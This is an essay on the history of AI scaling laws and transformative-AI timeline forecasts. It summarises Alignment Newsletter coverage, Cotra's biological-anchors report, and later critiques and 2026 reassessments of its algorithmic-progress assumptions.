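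A year later, *Newsletter #152* included a more precise criticism among its highlights. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, pointed out that researchers often tried many prompts and kept whichever did best on a large set of labelled examples. They therefore used many more examples to choose the prompt than the few it contained.

Perez and colleagues tested how well they could choose among about 12 prompts using typically only five examples. One method put four of the examples in the prompt, tested the model on the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. On one benchmark, the best prompt scored 5 to 6 percentage points higher than a random one, but choosing with so few examples recovered only 1 to 2 points of that. Shah concluded that typical few-shot results on the benchmark were probably 3 to 5 points too high. An error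 of that size is enough to change which of two similar methods looks better, but far too small to explain the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic.

In the same issue, Shah summarized a method by Brian Lester and colleagues that optimizes the prompt directly by adjusting the numbers that represent its words. The method needs a large dataset. With models of about 10 billion parameters, it worked as well as finetuning the whole model.

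### Images, video and mathematics

In February, Nicholas had wanted to see whether the scaling laws for language also held for vision, audio and reinforcement learning. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues answered the question for vision in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They trained Transformers on images, video, pictures with captions, and automatically generated mathematics problems. Issue #125 covered the results in November.

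To turn an image into something a language model can predict, they wrote out its pixels as a long list of colour values. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels became 3,072 tokens. For these pictures, they found that loss depended on the number of parameters $N$ as follows:

$$L(N) = 2.20 + \left(\frac{N}{63}\right)^{-0.13}$$

The 2.20 is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable the pictures are even to a perfect model. The second term is the part a larger model can remove. Increasing the model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters cuts this term by about a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.12, but total loss falls only from 2.36 to 2.32.

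Although a model with ten times the parameters predicts pixels only slightly better, that small gain could reflect a useful improvement in recognizing what a picture contains. When Henighan and colleagues finetuned the models to label photographs, the larger ones kept getting better at it, even at sizes where the loss on images had nearly stopped falling. Models trained from scratch on the same task got worse beyond a certain size.

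The same kind of formula fitted video and mathematics. For language, even GPT-3's results did not show where the loss would level off.

Some of the improvements with model size were very slow. According to Asya's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a model with a billion parameters used about 10% of the information in a caption when predicting the picture, and using 20% would take about 3 trillion parameters. In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than those they had trained on, but only to the extent that they had also improved on the training problems.

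Henighan and colleagues also found that the best model size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of training compute in every domain, which surprised Asya. DeepMind's 2022 estimate for language was nearer 0.5, so some of the agreement across domains may have come from how OpenAI trained its models.

They also offered an explanation for the conflict between the compute law and the data law in the January paper. Even a large model can learn only so much from each token. As models approach that limit, the compute law should bend towards the slower data law, and developers should use more of their compute to train on additional data, as DeepMind later advised.

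None of this covered audio or reinforcement learning, but Issue #125 included a study of how much experience reinforcement learning agents need to reach a fixed score. On Atari games, the amount halved every 10 to 18 months, mainly because of better algorithms rather than larger models. Asya contrasted this with the scaling results and thought that robotics, where data is scarce, still depended on finding better algorithms.

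She remained unsure how loss translated into performance on tasks people care about, and could not tell whether finetuning any of these models would have transformative effects, even with 100,000 times more compute. Shah was struck by how smoothly loss fell on mathematics, which seems to require reasoning. He suspected that "reasoning" is just a name for a certain level of capability, which models would reach gradually. The models were not yet at that level. He allowed that there might be a jump when they got there, but said he "wouldn't bet on it."

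GPT-3's arithmetic results do not fit this view easily. Its loss was in line with the trend from smaller models, but accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% between one model size and the next, a thirteenfold increase in parameters. Models between those sizes might have shown a more gradual rise. Still, the smooth loss curve was of little use for predicting when the ability would appear.

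### Pretraining loss in 2026

For years afterwards, the leading companies published little about the loss of their largest models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from this stage and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence.

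overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with the losses in the 2020 papers.

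The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took Pachocki's figures as confirmation from inside a leading company that pretraining was still producing gains.

The loss had also begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The 2020 power laws imply instead that the curve should gradually flatten if compute grows at a steady rate.

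The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. If it solved those problems in early 2026, it could have applied two years of accumulated research at once and then trained several larger models in quick succession. gw did not claim to know that this had happened, but called it the hypothesis to beat. If gw is right, much of the acceleration comes from catching up and should fade. The test itself also warrants caution, because a model trained on a larger share of code would improve on OpenAI's code without necessarily improving as much on other text.

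Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December about this mismatch between OpenAI's loss and two capability indices. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer.

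Data from other companies would help, and some has begun to appear. Jared Kaplan, who led the January 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and that no developer cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

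## Forecasts of transformative AI, July to October

### World output and a talk for sceptics

In June 2020, issue #105 of the newsletter opened with evidence from the history of economic growth about when AI would transform the economy, which loss curves could not show. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, studied the value of everything people have produced each year since 10,000 BCE.

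An exponential curve, in which output always takes the same time to double, fits this history badly because the doublings have sped up. A curve whose growth rate rises with output fits better. Without the random variation that Roodman also included, such a curve has the form

$$\frac{dY}{dt}=aY^{1+b},\qquad Y(t)=\left[ab\,(t^{*}-t)\right]^{-1/b}$$

where $Y$ is output, $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, and $t^{*}$ is the date at which output becomes infinite. Suppose one doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 200 years. Roodman's fitted curve goes to infinity near 2047.

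He also suggested that the acceleration happens because people can invest part of their output in better technology, which lets them produce more and then invest more. Economists' standard models instead treat technology as fixed or as improving at a fixed rate.

The recent past fits the model less well. Growth over the last 30 years was only around the 25th percentile of the model's predictions, and growth over the past 70 years looks much like an ordinary exponential. Nicholas, who summarized the work, could not tell which trend was the better guide to the future. Shah concluded that explosive growth "is in fact plausible, despite how crazy it initially sounds", although it would eventually hit some limit. One reader wondered why AI should continue a curve that began with the first towns, since a single cause would have to drive both. Roodman's model leaves that cause unspecified, so 2047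 is hardly a forecast of AI.

The same issue covered a talk by Asya Bergal, who also wrote summaries for the newsletter, on reasons to think human-level AI is not coming soon. If researchers were convinced that the chance within 20 years was below 5%, they might do less experimental work and more theory and movement-building. Bergal looked at three kinds of evidence. Experts surveyed usually gave a much higher chance than 5%, but their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When they estimated how much of their field's problem had been solved during their careers, junior researchers' answers implied decades to go, and senior researchers' implied centuries. Spending on compute would reach $200 billion in 2022 if it kept growing at the same rate, so its growth would have to slow. Some people also argued that deep learning lacked something essential, such as causal reasoning,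 but Bergal did not try to settle that question.

Shah did not find a chance under 5% very plausible. He thought a neural network could in principle represent almost any computation, so the question was whether training would find the right one. He again took GPT-3 as a sign that it might. He wrote that ruling out human-level AI within 20 years would require a fairly sophisticated analysis of how much compute would be available and how much such AI would need. Ajeya Cotra, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, was about to finish such an analysis.

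### From the brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer would be able to afford the compute to train a single "transformative model", one that could raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She compared the compute needed to train such a model, which falls as algorithms improve, with the compute a developer can buy, which grows as hardware gets cheaper and budgets get larger.

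Cotra spent most of her effort estimating how much compute a developer would need with the algorithms of 2020. She started from the human brain, which has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses (connections between neurons), each firing roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten because she expected 2020's algorithms to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

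Neural networks usually do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, in line with human speech and reaction times. Her central estimate was $3\times10^{14}$ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

She then estimated the training compute as

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed to train them, with $\alpha$ around 0.8. $H$ is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of data each data point takes.

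Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about a second. A customer-service model might need a horizon of a few minutes at most, the length of a call. But Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and no known training algorithm came close. GPT-3 had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Developers might therefore have to train a model to be good at learning, as evolution had done with animals. Evolution took about a generation to test a change, which suggested a horizon of months or years.

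Shortcuts might be possible if people rewarded steps that they expected to pay off later, or if skills learned over minutes carried over to longer tasks. In one of Cotra's simple calculations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

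She therefore split the brain-sized network into three cases and added three other biological anchors:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, long horizon | $3\times10^{33}$ | 10% |
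| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the smallest workable training run would need about that much compute. The weights add up to 90%, and she kept the other 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low, in which case she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

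The evolution estimate multiplies about $10^{21}$ animals alive at any time, each with roughly the brainpower of a nematode worm, by about a billion years. The lifetime anchor starts from only $10^{24}$ FLOP, about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. Cotra raised it a thousandfold because existing models needed far more experience than people do. Even so, she gave it little weight. She argued that if transformative AI took so little compute, some company would probably have built it already, and that the jump in economic growth would not fit the usual gradual improvement of technology.

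### When a training run becomes affordable

The medium-horizon anchor, which had the largest weight, requires $3\times10^{34}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 300 billion times as much as AlphaStar. To turn this estimate into a date, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years until it had fallen a thousandfold. OpenAI's image-classifier study had found a halving time of 16 months, but she expected slower progress on a transformative model because researchers could not optimize for it directly.

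On the other side of the comparison, she assumed that a dollar would buy $4\times10^{17}$ FLOP in 2025 and twice as much every 2.5 years. The budget for the largest training run would be a billion dollars in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based that limit on projects such as the Apollo programme. With US GDP of 21 trillion dollars in 2020, growing 3% a year, these inputs give:

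| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget (billions of dollars) | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $5\times10^{33}$ | $4\times10^{17}$ | 1 | $4\times10^{26}$ |
| 2035 | $2\times10^{32}$ | $6\times10^{18}$ | 32 | $2\times10^{29}$ |
| 2040 | $3\times10^{31}$ | $3\times10^{19}$ | 180 | $5\times10^{30}$ |
| 2044 | $3\times10^{31}$ | $8\times10^{19}$ | 430 | $3\times10^{31}$ |

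The run becomes affordable in about 2044. This simplified version treats the limits as hard stops, but Cotra's curves flatten gradually, which makes the date somewhat later.

Combining all the anchors gave a median of 2052. Epoch AI's summary puts the probability at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She guessed that possible delays from a lack of suitable data were roughly cancelled out by the chance that developers would find a cheaper route, such as a system that was superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. The earliest median she found plausible was 2040, and the latest was 2080. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) recalls that her probability by 2036 was roughly 15%.

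Cotra posted the work on LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that there might be errors. She had not yet fully incorporated the feedback she had received since July. She asked people not to post the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter because the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's official view.

### Shah's version

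Shah covered the report on 14 October in issue #121, "Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors". He "really liked" it and adopted its probabilities with a few changes, which gave him a median of about 2055. He wrote that he rarely found a quantitative model convincing enough to adopt its results.

He dropped the genome anchor because he doubted the usual scaling laws would apply to a network with so few parameters. He also moved weight towards shorter horizons, giving 30% to short, 40% to medium and 10% to long. He reasoned that even if a scientist took a year of 40-hour weeks to produce the equivalent of one data point, that was only about 7 million seconds, near the bottom of Cotra's long range.

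His other changes made his forecast later. He doubted that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, because the whole project would cost perhaps $10 billion, about 40% of Google's annual research budget. He also expected delays while developers made their systems aligned and reliable, and possibly a public backlash. His doubts about spending now look wrong, since Cotra's forecast of it turned out to be fairly close.

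Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared it to a climate model, and thought people should build their disagreements into it instead of averaging its answer with those of other methods. He thought transformative AI would need much less compute than Cotra expected, and later recalled adjusting each parameter in her spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. Cotra, Shah and Kokotajlo used the same framework but got dates spanning 25 years, so the answer depended heavily on judgements made outside the framework.

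### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the framework itself in an essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He saw no reason why future AI should need a similar amount of compute to brains or evolution, which use it in their own ways. Unlike natural selection, human researchers can have insights. He expected a change of method that could not be modelled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress, much as nobody could build a practical aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but people could by 1920. And if existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find better ones before then.

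Earlier forecasts gave him some reason for suspicion. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used estimates of the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. But around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict the late 2020s, a forecast that now looks much better.

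In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error. Unlike Kokotajlo, he did not think the method worked like a climate model, because it left out factors almost certain to matter. He used it to decide which probabilities were hard to defend. By 2060, he reasoned, even very wasteful training runs would probably be affordable, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI by then at 50%, and had trouble understanding estimates below 25% or above 75%.

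This answers the charge of false precision well and makes very late dates harder to defend. But Yudkowsky argued that AI could come much sooner, and an estimate of the compute brute force would need cannot rule that out. Karnofsky, who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, nonetheless had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%, as anyone whose median is now 2030 does.

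### Which inputs were wrong

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the original forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thought Cotra had been right about most of the difficult things. In his view, AI had improved mainly because developers used more compute, progress had been fairly smooth, and her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close.

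The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra's assumptions implied that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. She also didn't account for developers letting training runs last longer. Alexander compared growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. Cotra's forecast, and a 2023 extension of it by Tom Davidson, implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

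Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on the image-classifier study, and even its unadjusted figure of about 1.7 times a year would have been too low. Alexander attributes this to the study's task: matching an old image classifier was easy and left few improvements to find, while many remained at the frontier.

Her thousandfold limit on total improvement also affected the forecast. In the medium-horizon example above, tripling efficiency every year would bring the date forward from 2044 to about 2032 without the limit. With it, algorithms stop improving in 2026 and the date stays at 2044.

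When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander took this as evidence that the method was sound and that one bad input had made the forecast wrong. He also noted that Cotra had used single values for some of the most important inputs. If she had used ranges, her forecast would probably have given more probability to very early dates.

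*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply posted on LessWrong on 15 February, argued that a chain of rough guesses works only if each guess is reasonably close. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two usually give an answer within a factor of five, but one wild guess ruins the result. The author saw the evolution anchor, in which nematodes account for over 90% of the total, as a sign that the whole process had lost touch with reality. Alexander had replied to such complaints that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the middle one barely changes the date. The author compared this to defending an economist whose best and worst cases were the arrival of aliens and the return of Christ.

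The author also thought the change of method that Yudkowsky predicted had partly happened. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter countered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it could not replace growth in training for long.

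Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passed on another criticism, from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra's allowance for how much less efficient 2020 algorithms were than the brain drew on comparisons of inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph's point was that these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. In issue #121, Shah had noted that a forecast based only on the brain would have given the same compute requirement in 1980 as in 2020, as though algorithms had not improved. He presumed that the comparisons with nature solved this problem, because they would have shown a wider gap in the past. If Schneider-Joseph is right, they would not have, and the starting point for the whole calculation is less secure than Shah thought.

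The LessWrong author concluded that Cotra had been wrong and Yudkowsky right. Yudkowsky was closer on the direction of the error, but he gave few dates to check. His nearest thing to a forecast was an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, found it far from obvious that Cotra's timelines had aged worse.

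### Forecasts in 2026

In February 2026, Alexander wrote that current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later dates came mostly from people who expected existing methods to fail. Cotra's forecast of 2050, which had sounded bold less than six years earlier, now sounded late.

Forecasters now also measure AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person, a measure Cotra lacked. Alexander reported that models were working through tasks that take several hours and were approaching tasks that take a full day. He took this to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, but her horizon is the amount of data needed during training to tell whether a change to the model helped. As she had pointed out, a model trained on short tasks may still learn to do long ones.

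The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, uses task length to judge when AI will begin to speed up its own development substantially. Its forecasters guessed that this would require systems able to handle tasks that are a few weeks to a few months long.
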